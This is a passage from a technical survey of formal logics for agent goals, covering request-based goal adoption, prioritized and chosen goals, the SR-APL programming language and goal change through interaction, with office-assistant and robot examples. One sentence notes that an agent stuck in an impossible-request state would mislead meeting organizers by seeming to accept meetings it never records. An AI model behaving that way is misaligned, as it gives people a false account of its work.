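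They match Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are always true. The match is not exact when the agent is unsure. Suppose the caretaker says only that Room 4 may be closed. The fanatical assistant keeps the goal because she does not believe she will never get the room. The single-minded assistant has to drop it. In some worlds compatible with her beliefs, no branch leads to Room 4, so she no longer believes that getting the room is possible.

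### An impossible request

After the manager's request, the assistant wants only the paths on which the team has Room 4. In the 2005 request model, once she hears the caretaker's news, none of the paths she wants runs through a situation she considers possible, so every statement counts as a goal. She has both the goal of having Room 4 and the goal of not having it, and likewise for coffee. The safeguard that Shapiro and colleagues built in, refusing conflicting requests, does not help here because the conflict comes from a fact about the building.

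An impossible request makes every later request conflict with one of the assistant's goals, so she ignores everything that anyone asks of her. In the meeting scheduler, a personal agent in this state would also mislead the organizers by seeming to accept every meeting while recording none. More information cannot fix this, because in this model information only removes alternatives. The requester has to cancel the impossible request.

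### Choosing again after every action

Shapiro and Brewka keep the record of requests but no longer turn all of it into goals. They also replace knowledge with belief, because otherwise an agent could never return to a goal it had abandoned as impossible. If none of the futures still open includes Room 4, no later event can add one that does. An agent can therefore have reason to take up such a goal again only if it was mistaken in thinking the goal impossible. In place of K they use a relation B, which picks out the situations that the agent believes possible. They assume that the agent always believes at least one situation possible, and leave open how it revises its beliefs.

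The agent arrives at its goals in four steps:

1. It collects all the requests that nobody has cancelled.
2. It sorts them by priority. The ranking might favour certain requesters, or emergencies, and it allows ties.
3. It goes down the list from the top. It accepts each request that is compatible with its beliefs and with the requests accepted so far, and passes over the others.
4. It wants the paths that no accepted request excludes. Its goals are whatever is true on all of these paths that run through a situation it believes possible.

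The test in step 3 is *B-consistency*. A set of requests α is B-consistent if some path runs through a situation that the agent believes possible and no request in α excludes that path:

BCons(agt, α, s) ≝ ∃s′, s″ (B(agt, s″, s) ∧ s″ ≼ s′ ∧ ∀ψ (ψ ∈ α ⊃ ¬REQUESTED(agt, ψ, s′, s)))

Adding any other request to the accepted set would make it B-inconsistent. The model keeps the requests that the agent does not accept. Because the definitions refer to the agent's current beliefs and requests, its goals can change after any action, and the model needs no separate rules for dropping and readopting goals. According to Shapiro and Brewka, John Bell and Zhisheng Huang had already tested all of an agent's goals together against its beliefs in 1997, but had not considered readopting a goal that the agent once believed impossible.

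Suppose that on Monday the manager asks for Room 4, a colleague asks for Room 6 and someone else asks for coffee. The assistant ranks the requests in that order. The five possible outcomes for Thursday are the same as before: Room 4 with coffee (1) or without (2), Room 6 with coffee (3) or without (4), and neither room nor coffee (5). The assistant does not yet know whether Room 4 is open.

| Day | What she believes | Outcomes she believes possible | Requests she accepts | Outcome she wants |
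|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Room 4 may be open or closed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Room 4, coffee | 1 |
| Tuesday | Room 4 is closed | 3, 4, 5 | Room 6, coffee | 3 |
| Wednesday | Room 4 is open after all | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Room 4, coffee | 1 |

On Monday either room is possible, but the team cannot meet in both. She accepts Room 4, passes over Room 6 and accepts the request for coffee, which is compatible with Room 4. On Tuesday the caretaker tells her that Room 4 is closed, so she passes over that request and accepts Room 6 instead. On Wednesday he says that he misread his list and that the closed room is Room 14. She goes back to Room 4 without the manager having to ask again.

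This works only if she records requests that conflict with her goals, as she does under Shapiro and Brewka's formula. Under the stricter rule in their text, she would not have recorded the colleague's request for Room 6 and could not have turned to it on Tuesday. Recording every request also helps with cancellations. If the manager withdraws the request for Room 4, the colleague's request for Room 6 is still on record, and she can now accept it.

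The record does not include the purpose of a request. If the manager's request had been the only one, the record would have contained Room 4 but not the meeting the manager wanted it for, so on Tuesday the assistant would not have had the goal of finding another room. Bratman, Israel and Pollack's agent would have looked for other means to the same end.

### What Shapiro and Brewka prove

Their first theorem is that an agent's goals are always consistent. The agent always believes at least one situation is possible, and it accepts a request only if it would still want some path through such a situation. It therefore always has a wanted path that it believes possible.

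The theorem on dropping goals follows from this. If the agent believes that ψ will never be true, it does not have the goal that ψ eventually be true, since ψ is never true on that surviving path. The agent therefore loses the goal if an action brings about this belief.

The theorem on adoption is weaker than its counterpart in the 2005 model, which guaranteed that an agent would adopt any request that did not conflict with its goals. Here the agent is certain to adopt a request only if the request is B-consistent and ranks above every other request. The proof also assumes that the request itself does not change which situations the agent believes possible.

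Shapiro and Brewka prove nothing about readoption, the main novelty of their model, and their formulas mishandle some changes of belief. A request excludes only paths that run through situations the agent believed possible when the request arrived. This restriction was harmless in the knowledge version, where alternatives disappear but new ones never appear. But suppose the assistant had been sure on Monday that Room 4 was open. The three requests would then have excluded no path on which it is closed. On Tuesday those are the only paths she believes possible, so all three requests pass the test together, even the ones for Room 4 and Room 6, and none of them has any effect. She loses the goal of having coffee, although the caretaker's news did not concern coffee. Her goals return on Wednesday because she returns to her old belief. The model would avoid this if each request also excluded paths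 through situations that the agent does not currently believe possible.

### Goals believed achieved

An agent should also stop pursuing a goal that it has achieved. Shapiro and Brewka leave this for later work but sketch a solution. They call a request for ψ *live* if the agent believes that ψ has been false at every moment since the last request for it. Before choosing its goals, the agent sets aside requests that are not live. It keeps a record of these requests so that it can take them up again if it stops believing they were fulfilled.

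Suppose the assistant books Room 6 and receives a confirmation. She believes she has the room, so the request is no longer live. An hour later the facilities desk writes that the system sent the confirmation in error and the booking never went through. She now believes she has not had the room at any time since the colleague asked, so the request is live again and she goes back to trying to book the room.

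If the booking had gone through and another department had then taken the room from her, the request would not become live, because she would still believe that she had held the room for an hour. The goal returns after a revision of her beliefs but not after an update. This works for a goal such as delivering a message, which stays done even if the recipient loses the message. It works badly for the room booking, because the colleague wants the team to have the room on Thursday. Specifying that time in the request solves the problem, because holding the booking for an hour on Wednesday would then not count as success.

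*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an earlier paper on a programming language for agents, treats the two cases alike. An agent in this language has a goal if the goal follows from a stored list of goals and the agent does not currently believe it is true. If the list contains "Room 6 and coffee" and the agent believes it has the room, only coffee remains a goal. If the agent stops believing it has the room, for whatever reason, having the room becomes a goal again.

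The definition of a live request also makes an agent give up too soon when it is unsure whether it has achieved its goal. Suppose the assistant has sent the booking form but has heard nothing. She does not believe she has the room, but she no longer believes she has been without it all along, so the request is not live and she stops pursuing it. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, she could drop the goal only once she believed she had the room. Shapiro and Brewka could get the same result by setting a request aside only when the agent believes that ψ has been true at some point since the request.

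An agent must not treat a goal as achieved just because it expects to achieve it. Otherwise the assistant might reason that she is going to ring the facilities desk, that ringing will get her the room, and that she therefore no longer needs to ring. Drew McDermott described this mistake in 1982 as the "Little Nell" problem. Rao and Georgeff's agent avoids the mistake because it can also work out that it may fail if it does not act on its intentions.

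### Requests of equal rank

Khan and Lespérance object to how Shapiro and Brewka's agent handles ties. Suppose the assistant gives the manager and the colleague equal priority, so Room 4 and Room 6 rank equally. The axioms allow her to choose either, so we can't predict from the theory which room she will try to book. She may also switch from Room 4 to Room 6 even though Room 4 has not become impossible or less important.

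Khan and Lespérance say that any action could set off such a switch, but the axioms are a little stricter. The sorting step uses a function that takes a set of requests and returns one that no other request in the set outranks, so the same set always yields the same order. The assistant would not change rooms just because she had walked to the lift. But the objection still holds when the set changes, because the function may then break the same tie differently. If someone now asks for coffee, which she can have in either room, she may drop Room 4 and take up Room 6.

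Khan and Lespérance's model allows only one goal at each level of priority, so one of any two goals always ranks higher. The ranking and the agent's knowledge then determine which goals it pursues. Khan and Lespérance grant that a ranking with ties might seem more general, but argue that it does not specify what a rational agent should do when two equally important goals clash.

A total order requires someone to rank every pair of goals, including pairs between which the agent has no preference. If the assistant does not mind whose request she grants, a strict ranking makes her behaviour predictable but misdescribes what she wants. A fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the older request first, would prevent the unexplained switches while still treating the two requests as equally important. The agent would in effect use a total order to choose between goals, though its preferences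 would not have to form one.

Even with a total order or a rule for ties, the agent would still abandon its choices when a better option appears. Suppose the manager's request ranks higher, and on Tuesday afternoon the assistant books Room 6 and tells the team. When the caretaker corrects himself on Wednesday, she switches straight back to Room 4 in both models. On Bratman's account she could reasonably stay with Room 6, because other people have arranged their day around it and the gain from moving may be small. Khan and Lespérance accept that their agent's chosen goals are less stable than Bratman's intentions, and that one could accuse the agent of wasting resources by trying to improve its choice at every step. They propose as future work an agent that reconsiders its chosen goals only under specific conditions.

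## Ranked goals and the choice of which to pursue

*A Logical Account of Prioritized Goals and their Dynamics* (Khan and Lespérance, 2009) describes an agent that, like Shapiro and Brewka's, keeps goals it cannot currently pursue and chooses again which to pursue after every action. But its goals need not come from requests, and no two of them have the same rank. Khan and Lespérance's 2010 paper gives a fuller version of the model.

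In this model, a *prioritized goal* is a ranked desire, which may be impossible or conflict with the agent's other desires. A *chosen goal* is a prioritized goal selected because it is consistent with what the agent knows and with its higher-ranked goals. Chosen goals correspond to intentions.

### Infinite paths and priority levels

In the request models, a path ends at the situation Then, so a goal can concern only what happens up to that point. Khan and Lespérance instead use infinite sequences of situations, in which each situation after the first results from an action that was possible in the one before. An agent can therefore have goals with no end date, such as always being rich. They write □Φ for "Φ is true at every point on the path" and ◇Φ for "Φ is true at some point on the path". Infinite paths require that some action is always possible, but they argue that a situation with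 no possible action would be artificial.

Every priority level has its own accessibility relation. G(p, n, s) means that in situation s, path p satisfies the agent's goal at level n and starts from a situation with the same history of actions as s. Level 0 is the highest. The agent has the prioritized goal φ at level n if φ is true on all the paths at that level:

PGoal(φ, n, s) ≝ ∀p (G(p, n, s) ⊃ φ(p))

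Each level contains one goal, which may have several parts, and the selection accepts or rejects that goal as a whole. Suppose an agent puts "get a PhD and learn the piano" at one level. If something rules out the PhD, that level no longer gives her a reason to learn the piano either. If she had put learning the piano at its own level, she could still pursue it.

G does not depend on what the agent knows, so a level may contain paths that she knows to be impossible. The model removes these before it makes any choice:

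G_R(p, n, s) ≝ G(p, n, s) ∧ ∃s′ (Starts(p, s′) ∧ K(s′, s))

A path passes this test only if it starts from a situation that could be the actual one, for all the agent knows. Khan and Lespérance work with knowledge, not belief, and assume that the agent learns of every action that occurs.

### Choosing level by level

The agent starts with all the paths that she knows to be possible and goes through the levels from the top. At each level she checks whether any of the remaining paths satisfies the goal. If some do, she keeps only those, and the level is *active*. If none does, she ignores the level and carries on with the same paths as before. G∩(p, n, s) means that path p is still in the running after level n:

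- For level 0: G∩(p, 0, s) ≡ ∃s′ (Starts(p, s′) ∧ K(s′, s)) ∧ (G_R(p, 0, s) ∨ ¬∃p′ G_R(p′, 0, s))
- For n > 0: G∩(p, n, s) ≡ G∩(p, n−1, s) ∧ (G_R(p, n, s) ∨ ¬∃p′ (G∩(p′, n−1, s) ∧ G_R(p′, n, s)))

Her chosen goals are whatever is true on all the paths that remain after every level:

CGoal(φ, s) ≝ ∀p (∀n G∩(p, n, s) ⊃ φ(p))

Khan and Lespérance give the example of an agent who wants always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point and always to be happy, in that order of priority. She knows that she could achieve each goal on its own, and that she could always be both rich and happy, but that getting a PhD is incompatible with either of the other two goals. She then goes bankrupt, so she can no longer achieve her first goal of always being rich.

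| Level | Goal | Before the bankruptcy | After the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always be rich | Active | Inactive, because it is impossible |
| 1 | Get a PhD | Inactive, because it conflicts with level 0 | Active |
| 2 | Always be happy | Active | Inactive, because it conflicts with level 1 |

Before the bankruptcy, level 0 leaves only the paths on which she is always rich. None of them includes a PhD, so she ignores level 1. She is always happy on some of them, so she keeps those, and her chosen goals are wealth and happiness. After the bankruptcy, no possible path satisfies level 0, so she considers all the possible paths at level 1 and keeps those with a PhD. None of these is a path on which she is always happy, so she ignores level 2.

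She therefore stops pursuing happiness, although it is as achievable as before and she has not decided to give it up. Happiness was a chosen goal only because her goal of being rich kept the PhD from being chosen. She would also stop pursuing happiness if she dropped the goal of being rich. Cohen and Levesque's agent may not give up a persistent goal for such a reason.

The definition of CGoal above follows a later paper by the same authors. The 2010 paper instead counts φ as a chosen goal if, for every level from 0 up, φ is true on all the paths left after that level. Taken literally, this would exclude happiness even before the bankruptcy, because she is unhappy on some of the paths left after level 0. The later definition gives the result the example requires.

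### Adopting, dropping and moving forward

Two actions change the list directly. With adopt(φ, n), the agent inserts φ at level n and moves the goal that was there, and all those below it, down one level. She can do this only if she does not already have φ as a prioritized goal at any level. She can perform drop(φ) only if she does. This action replaces every goal in the list that implies φ, including any that combines φ with something else, with a trivial goal that requires only that the actions so far have happened.

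To change a goal's rank, she has to drop the goal and adopt it again. If she came to care more about happiness than about the PhD, she could drop happiness and readopt it at level 1, which would push the PhD down to level 2. When she then went bankrupt, she would keep the goal of being happy.

The successor state axiom for G determines which paths make up each level after any action a. Let F(n) be the old paths at level n, moved forward by one step, and let H be all the paths that start from a situation with the same history as do(a, s):

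| Action a | Paths at level n afterwards |
|---|---|
| adopt(φ, m) | F(n) if n < m; the paths in H on which φ is true if n = m; F(n−1) if n > m |
| drop(φ) | H if φ was a prioritized goal at level n; otherwise F(n) |
| Any other action | F(n) |

Moving a level forward after action a discards the paths whose next action is not a and removes the first situation from the rest. If the assistant's goal is to ring the facilities desk next and then write to the team, then after she rings, her goal is to write to the team next. If she wants either Room 4 or Room 6 and an action makes Room 4 impossible, her remaining goal is to get Room 6.

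The same step deals with achieved goals. Once the agent has her PhD, every continuation completes a path on which she gets a PhD at some point, so the level no longer excludes any of them. The model therefore needs no counterpart to Shapiro and Brewka's test for live requests.

Moving forward can also leave a level with no paths. Suppose the assistant has the goal of ringing the desk next, but a colleague's message arrives first. None of the paths at that level begins with the message, so all of them disappear. The selection ignores the empty level, but every condition holds trivially on an empty set of paths, so every condition now counts as one of her prioritized goals. Taken literally, the precondition for adopt then prevents her from adopting anything until she clears the level by dropping a goal. Going bankrupt has the same effect on the goal of always being rich. The precondition could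 avoid this by ignoring empty levels.

### What the propositions guarantee

Khan and Lespérance prove the following about an agent of this kind.

| Property | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent never has a contradiction as a chosen goal. | None |
| Realism | Whatever she knows to be inevitable is a chosen goal. | None |
| Adoption | After adopt(φ, n), φ is a prioritized goal at level n. | None |
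| | It is also a chosen goal. | Her chosen goals from the levels above n allow her to adopt φ next and φ to be true from then on. |
| Dropping | After drop(φ), what remained of φ is no longer a prioritized goal at the levels where she had it. | What remained of φ is not inevitable. |
| Persistence of a prioritized goal ◇Φ | She still has the goal after the next action, perhaps at another level. | She knows that Φ is not yet true, and the action is not a drop. |
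| Persistence of a chosen goal ◇Φ | It is still a chosen goal after the next action. | As in the row above. In addition, ◇Φ is the whole goal at its level, she adopts nothing at that level or higher, and her chosen goals from higher levels still allow ◇Φ afterwards. |

The agent's chosen goals are consistent because she never applies a goal that would leave her without a path. Even if all her goals are impossible, she keeps every path that she knows to be possible. This argument works only if the list of goals is finite, but the 2010 paper allows infinitely many. Suppose level 0 contains the goal of ringing the desk at some point, and each lower level n contains the goal of not ringing it within the next n actions. The assistant can satisfy the goals down to any given level by ringing late enough, so every level is active. But no path satisfies them all, so under the definition of CGoal above,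 every statement would be one of her chosen goals.

Under realism, an agent's goals include things she has no interest in, such as the pain that comes with a filling. Khan and Lespérance reply that these things hold in the worlds she intends to bring about, but she is not pursuing them. To make this distinction, Khan and Lespérance define a *primary chosen goal*, which must follow from the goal at a single active level. Before the bankruptcy, wealth and happiness are each a primary chosen goal, but their conjunction is not, because it follows only from two levels together. Similarly, a patient can have the filling as a primary chosen goal without having the pain as one.

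The condition on adoption lets a new goal displace lower-ranked ones. Suppose that, before the bankruptcy, the agent considers the goal of running a company. She knows that this is compatible with always being rich but not with always being happy. If she adopts the goal at level 1, it becomes a chosen goal and happiness becomes inactive. If she adopts it at level 3, below happiness, it goes on the list but stays inactive.

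A dropped goal may still be a chosen goal, because it may follow from the goals that remain. The wording of a goal does not matter, since logically equivalent goals have the same effect on the agent's primary chosen goals when they are adopted or when they are dropped. In the 2005 request model, by contrast, a cancellation had to repeat the request in its original form.

Under its last condition, the proposition protects a chosen goal only while the higher-ranked goals allow it. The chosen goal may therefore not persist when one of those goals becomes active again, as happened with happiness. Khan and Lespérance add in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change* that forbidding the agent to drop any goal is probably stricter than necessary, because dropping an unrelated goal should do no harm.

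### Does the agent maximize its utility?

Khan and Lespérance say that their agent maximizes her utility, but they do not define a utility function. She chooses the set of goals that is best according to the ranking. Sets are compared *lexicographically*, as words are ordered in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A lower-ranked goal can affect the result only among paths that do equally well on every higher-ranked goal.

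Some utility functions give the same choices. Suppose wealth is worth 4, the PhD 2 and happiness 1. Before the bankruptcy, the best available combination is wealth and happiness, worth 5. Afterwards, it is the PhD, worth 2. This works because each goal is worth more than all the lower-ranked goals combined, and such values exist for any finite list of goals.

With other values, the agent can choose badly. Suppose the PhD is worth 5, happiness is worth 4, and she has another goal at level 3, living near her family, which is also worth 4. She could live near her family and always be happy, but could do neither while also getting a PhD. After the bankruptcy, the rule selects the PhD over the other two goals, which are worth 8 together. It would still select the PhD however many goals were added at lower levels.

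The rule also ignores probability. A goal passes the test if at least one path that the agent knows to be possible satisfies it, even if that path depends on events outside her control. Suppose her top goal is to be rich at some point, and the only remaining way is to win the lottery. If this goal is incompatible with a PhD, she will not pursue the PhD as long as she might still win. The PhD would usually have the higher expected utility. The claim that the agent maximizes her utility is therefore true only if she would give up any number of lower-ranked goals for the slightest chance of a higher one.

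### Optimizing or staying committed

Bratman held that an agent's intentions filter new options. Normally the agent does not consider options that are incompatible with what she already intends, but she may override the filter, for instance when a new option is much better. Khan and Lespérance describe the chosen goals in their theory as intentions with an override that always operates. They accept that this is an idealization, but argue that we need a clear account of ideal rationality to see what a more limited agent gives up.

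In Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language*, they found the idealization unsuitable for programming. An agent whose chosen goals keep shifting spends a lot of effort on working out new intentions and plans, and programmers find its behaviour hard to predict. They therefore removed the override altogether, by making three changes:

1. The agent starts with goals that she knows to be possible and compatible with one another.
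2. She cannot adopt a goal that is incompatible with her chosen goals.
3. She permanently drops any goal that becomes impossible or comes into conflict with higher-ranked chosen goals.

Khan (2018), in *Rational Agents*, his doctoral dissertation, develops both versions and calls them the *optimizing* and the *committed* agent.

A committed agent could not start with all three goals in the bankruptcy example. Suppose she starts with the goals of being rich and being happy. When she goes bankrupt, she drops the first and keeps the second. If someone then suggests a PhD, she has to refuse. Her ranking matters only when news makes two of her current goals incompatible. For example, the assistant whose meeting turned out to clash with her train would drop whichever goal she ranked lower.

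The committed agent is more stable because she does not keep alternatives. If happiness later became impossible too, she would not have the PhD on her list to fall back on, whereas the optimizing agent would already be working towards it. The optimizing agent switches goals even for a small gain, while the committed agent refuses to switch even for a large one. Neither version represents the drawbacks of reconsidering, which Bratman weighs against the possible gain.

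### Goals adopted for the sake of other goals

An agent usually adopts some goals as means to others, and should give up the means when she gives up the end. In the paper on subgoals, Khan and Lespérance ensure this by having the agent add a level containing ψ ∧ φ when she adopts ψ as a subgoal of φ. drop(φ) removes every level that implies φ, including this one.

In their example, the agent knows that she can always be rich by always working hard, and that she can always work hard by always being energetic. She adopts hard work as a subgoal of wealth, then energy as a subgoal of hard work, and later drops hard work.

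| Level | After adopting both subgoals | After dropping hard work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rich | Rich |
| 1 | PhD | PhD |
| 2 | Happy | Happy |
| 3 | Rich and hard-working | Trivial goal |
| 4 | Rich, hard-working and energetic | Trivial goal |

The goal of being energetic disappears along with the goal of working hard, but the goal of being rich stays. If she had gone bankrupt instead, levels 0, 3 and 4 would all have become impossible, so she would have stopped pursuing both subgoals without having to drop them.

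Khan and Lespérance also want an agent to give up a subgoal once she has achieved its parent, but storing the two together does not make her do so. Suppose the assistant has the goal of getting a room and the subgoal of ringing the facilities desk. Before she rings, a colleague books a room for her. The combined level now requires nothing more about the room, but it still requires her to ring, so she would keep trying until she dropped that goal separately.

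In this paper, new subgoals go to the bottom of the list, where other goals can block them. If working hard is incompatible with always being happy, the agent in the table has both wealth and happiness as chosen goals but does not pursue hard work, the means she picked for becoming rich. In the later paper on programming, Khan and Lespérance place a subgoal immediately below its parent, arguing that a means should have a similar priority to its end. Hard work would then rank above happiness, which would become inactive.

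### A programming language based on the model

That paper presents SR-APL (Simple Rational Agent Programming Language), in which a programmer gives an agent ranked goals and a library of plans for achieving them. SR-APL addresses a weakness of existing agent languages, which let an agent pick a plan for one goal without checking whether it would prevent the agent from achieving another.

The authors illustrate the weakness with four blocks on a table, coloured blue, yellow, green and red. The agent can stack one block on another but cannot take it off. One goal is a tower with green on top of any block but yellow, and the other is a tower with blue on top of any block but red. An agent programmed in a typical language might plan to put green on blue for the first goal and blue on green for the second. Either plan would work alone, but carrying out one makes the other goal impossible. An SR-APL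 agent accepts neither plan, because each is incompatible with one of its chosen goals. It has to put green on red and blue on yellow.

SR-APL uses the committed version of the model and stores plans in the same list as goals, each plan as a subgoal of the goal it serves. The agent can adopt a plan only if its chosen goals leave at least one path on which it carries out the plan. Because the agent may have several plans under way at once, the goal of carrying out a plan allows other actions in between. But this would also let the agent delay a plan with pointless actions. For example, the assistant could make any number of cups of tea before ringing the desk and still satisfy the goal of ringing it. SR-APL therefore keeps a second list, of the plans the agent is currently executing, and the agent must normally take its next action from one of these.

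The compatibility check does not cover every future step, because a plan may contain subgoals for which the agent has not yet chosen a plan. Suppose the assistant intends to print the agenda and to lend a colleague the last of the paper. She may lend the paper first, since she could still print the agenda after fetching more. But fetching paper is not part of either plan, so she gets stuck. Under a repair rule, she then searches for a sequence of actions that would allow her plans to continue, and adopts it as a new plan.

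Khan and Lespérance prove that the agent never performs an action that its chosen goals exclude, and that in the blocks example it always builds both towers. These results assume that no events occur outside the agent's control. The two authors explain that such events can defeat even the best plan, and that it is not obvious what rational behaviour means when these events are possible. The proofs about behaviour therefore do not cover news like the caretaker's, although the underlying model of goals does. Khan and Lespérance present SR-APL as the specification of an ideal language and leave practical versions, which would have to restrict the reasoning, for later work.

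### Several agents

*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) gives each of several agents its own ranked list of goals. It uses the same selection rule but calls the result the agent's intentions. The aim is to explain what an agent does by finding the earlier actions that caused its intentions. In the paper's example, a rescue drone can reach its destination through either of two places. Its top goal is to arrive, and its second is to go through a particular one of them. There is a thunderstorm at that place, but only the controller knows this, so at first the drone intends to achieve both goals.

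A drone cannot fly to a place where it knows there is a storm. If the controller tells it about the storm, the second goal becomes inactive, and the drone is left with the other route. An observer could then trace the drone's choice of route to the controller's message, although the message only reported the weather.

The controller can also change the drone's list directly. Khan replaces adopt and drop with a single action by which one agent requests a goal of another. He needs no rule for refusing requests because he considers only cooperative agents, which always respect the controller's requests.

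## Whose instructions change an agent's goals, and how

Khan's agents always do what their controller asks. This rule is enough while only one person gives instructions, but when two people want incompatible things, someone has to decide whom the agent should serve.

Suppose an office robot has time for one errand before noon. At nine o'clock a visitor asks it to go to the post office. At ten its owner asks it to go to the bank, and at eleven the visitor asks it to go to the bakery. It has not yet set off. Three simple rules send it to three different places:

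| Rule | Errand after nine | After ten | After eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Post office | Post office | Post office |
| Owner first | Post office | Bank | Bank |
| Latest first | Post office | Bank | Bakery |

The agents in the 2005 request model follow the first rule, and Shapiro and colleagues call them "maximally cooperative". But a visitor can then block the owner by asking earlier, and the owner can't cancel the visitor's request.

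Under the latest-first rule, the last person to speak controls the robot, so two people taking turns making conflicting requests could keep it in the lobby all morning. This rule applies the Success postulate to requests.

Putting the owner first avoids both problems, but the robot must be able to recognise its owner. It also needs a second rule for requests from people of equal standing. For example, if the owner calls off the trip to the bank, the robot must choose between the visitor's two errands. Ranking requests only by who made them would send the robot to the bank even when the visitor urgently needs a first-aid kit, so the ranking should also allow for emergencies, as Shapiro and Brewka's can.

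Khan and Lespérance's ranked list can represent all three rules, because their agent can adopt a new goal at any level. Under first come, first served, the robot adds each new errand to the bottom of the list, and under latest first, it adds each one to the top. To put the owner first, it places the owner's errands above everyone else's. The errands it passes over stay on the list.

### Sixteen ways to respond to a proposal

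Under all three rules, the robot accepts or rejects a request as a whole. People also compromise, take up part of a suggestion, or reject one because of who made it. *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2020) adds a wider range of responses to the ranked-list model. These come from the Elementary Pragmatic Model (EPM), a family therapy tool that draws on Gregory Bateson's account of the mind as working through interaction.

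The EPM describes how one person's wishes change after another person makes a proposal. It sorts the available options into four groups: those proposed by both people, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. A *relational style* specifies which of these groups the first person wants afterwards. Each group can be included or excluded, so there are 2⁴ = 16 styles, numbered F0 to F15.

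In De Giacomo and Lespérance's example, Fred and Barney are deciding what to do at home. They can watch a film, play cards, have tea in the garden or go out. Fred suggests a film or cards, and Barney suggests a film or tea. The film is therefore the shared option, and going out is the one that neither proposed. Assuming that they will do only one thing, Fred's wishes after the exchange are as follows:

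| What Fred takes from the two proposals | If he excludes other options | If he also wants other options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F0: nothing | F8: going out |
| What both proposed | F1: film | F9: film or going out |
| What only he proposed | F2: cards | F10: cards or going out |
| Everything he proposed | F3: film or cards | F11: film, cards or going out |
| What only Barney proposed | F4: tea | F12: tea or going out |
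| Everything Barney proposed | F5: film or tea | F13: film, tea or going out |
| What only one of them proposed | F6: cards or tea | F14: cards, tea or going out |
| Everything either proposed | F7: film, cards or tea | F15: anything |

De Giacomo and Lespérance match three of these styles to the usual responses to an order. An agent that obeys is an acceptor (F5), one that adapts its earlier goal to the order is a sharer (F1), and one that refuses is a maintainer (F3).

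Other styles are harder to defend. The EPM nicknames F10 "Mary-Mary quite contrary" because Fred rejects everything Barney suggests, including the film Fred himself had wanted. Under F12, the "pseudoaltruist" style, Fred reverses his original wishes, and would have done so whatever Barney had proposed. He seems accommodating because he gives up both of his own suggestions and is willing to have tea. De Giacomo and Lespérance accept that some styles may seem irrational, perhaps because they inflame conflicts or are creative. They include these styles to describe how people behave, not prescribe how they should.

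### From styles to goal changes

Let ψ₁ be Fred's goal and ψ₂ be Barney's. A style F determines Fred's new goal by the formula:

map(F, ψ₁, ψ₂) ≝ (U₄ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂) ∨ (U₃ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂) ∨ (U₂ ∧ ¬ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂) ∨ (U₁ ∧ ¬ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂)

Each U is true if the style includes the corresponding group of options. For F5, U₄ and U₂ are true and the other two are false, so the formula reduces to ψ₂. Fred then changes his list of goals in four steps:

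1. He finds the highest level at which he has ψ₁.
2. He finds the most specific goal that ψ₁ serves and that is compatible with ψ₂.
3. He drops ψ₁, unless his style is F1, F2 or F3.
4. He adopts the new goal at the level from step 1, as a subgoal of the goal from step 2.

(The paper's program performs step 3 before step 2. Taken literally, step 2 then fails, because ψ₁ is no longer one of Fred's goals and so no longer serves another.)

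At the start, level 0 of Fred's list contains a trivial goal, level 1 the goal of doing some activity, and level 2 the goal of watching a film or playing cards. Barney's proposal is compatible with doing some activity, so that remains the parent goal. Four of the styles then work as follows:

| Style | What Fred drops | What he adopts at level 2 | What he now wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, sharer | Nothing | ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | Film |
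| F5, acceptor | ψ₁ | ψ₂ | Film or tea |
| F8, creative | ψ₁ | ¬ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂ | Going out |
| F10, contrary | ψ₁ | ¬ψ₂ | Cards or going out |

Under F8, the new goal only rules out the film, cards and tea. Fred wants to go out because he still has the goal of doing some activity and no other activity is left. De Giacomo and Lespérance say that keeping the parent goal gives the creative response a context and avoids disrupting unrelated goals. Keeping the parent goal also makes F0 milder than described. Fred is supposed to decide that they should do nothing, but he still has the goal of doing some activity, so his chosen goals are the same as under F15.

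The result for F1 depends on the assumption that Fred and Barney will do only one thing. The paper's goals require only that an activity happen eventually. If the two could do several things, they could satisfy both goals by playing cards and then having tea, without watching the film they both wanted.

De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that after the exchange Fred has the new goal at the level of the old one. The new goal is also a chosen goal if its parent is one and it is compatible with his higher-ranked chosen goals. Someone who accepts a proposal may therefore still not act on it. For example, suppose Barney suggests an early night with no activity. Under F5, Fred drops his goal of a film or cards and adopts the early night at level 2. But the early night conflicts with his goal at level 1, so it is inactive, and Fred wants some activity but doesn't mind which.

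These styles can also reproduce the three rules for the robot. Suppose it is already planning to go to the post office when its owner mentions the bank. As a sharer, it adopts the goal of doing both. This is impossible, so the new goal is inactive. The axiom has moved the original goal down one level without removing it, so the robot still goes to the post office. A robot that is a sharer towards everyone would therefore follow the first-come rule. One that is an acceptor towards everyone would follow the latest-first rule, and one that is an acceptor towards its owner and a sharer towards visitors would put its owner first. Unlike a robot with the ranked list, an acceptor drops its old errand completely, so it can't go back to it later.

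The style is an input to the model, and the model does not itself give the owner's proposals more weight than a stranger's. De Giacomo and Lespérance leave two questions for later work: how an agent should select a style for each situation, and how trust and social norms affect its goals.

### Amending a goal by adding to it

People often want to correct an instruction they gave earlier. They could cancel the old goal and state a new one, but this takes time, and the agent may already have started work. Chitta Baral and Jicheng Zhao therefore wanted a language in which people can change a goal just by adding to what they have already said, a property John McCarthy called *elaboration tolerance*.

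They start from linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for stating conditions on a sequence of states. In LTL, adding a statement can only rule out plans. An exception has to allow some plans that were previously ruled out, so the language must be *non-monotonic*, meaning that an added statement can cancel an earlier conclusion.

Baral and Zhao, in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification*, introduced a first version, N-LTL, in 2007. Its user attaches a label to any part of a goal that may need exceptions. Zhao (2010), in *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, his dissertation, gives the example of an agent that has to keep p true while it works towards s:

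g : □[r]p ∧ ◇s

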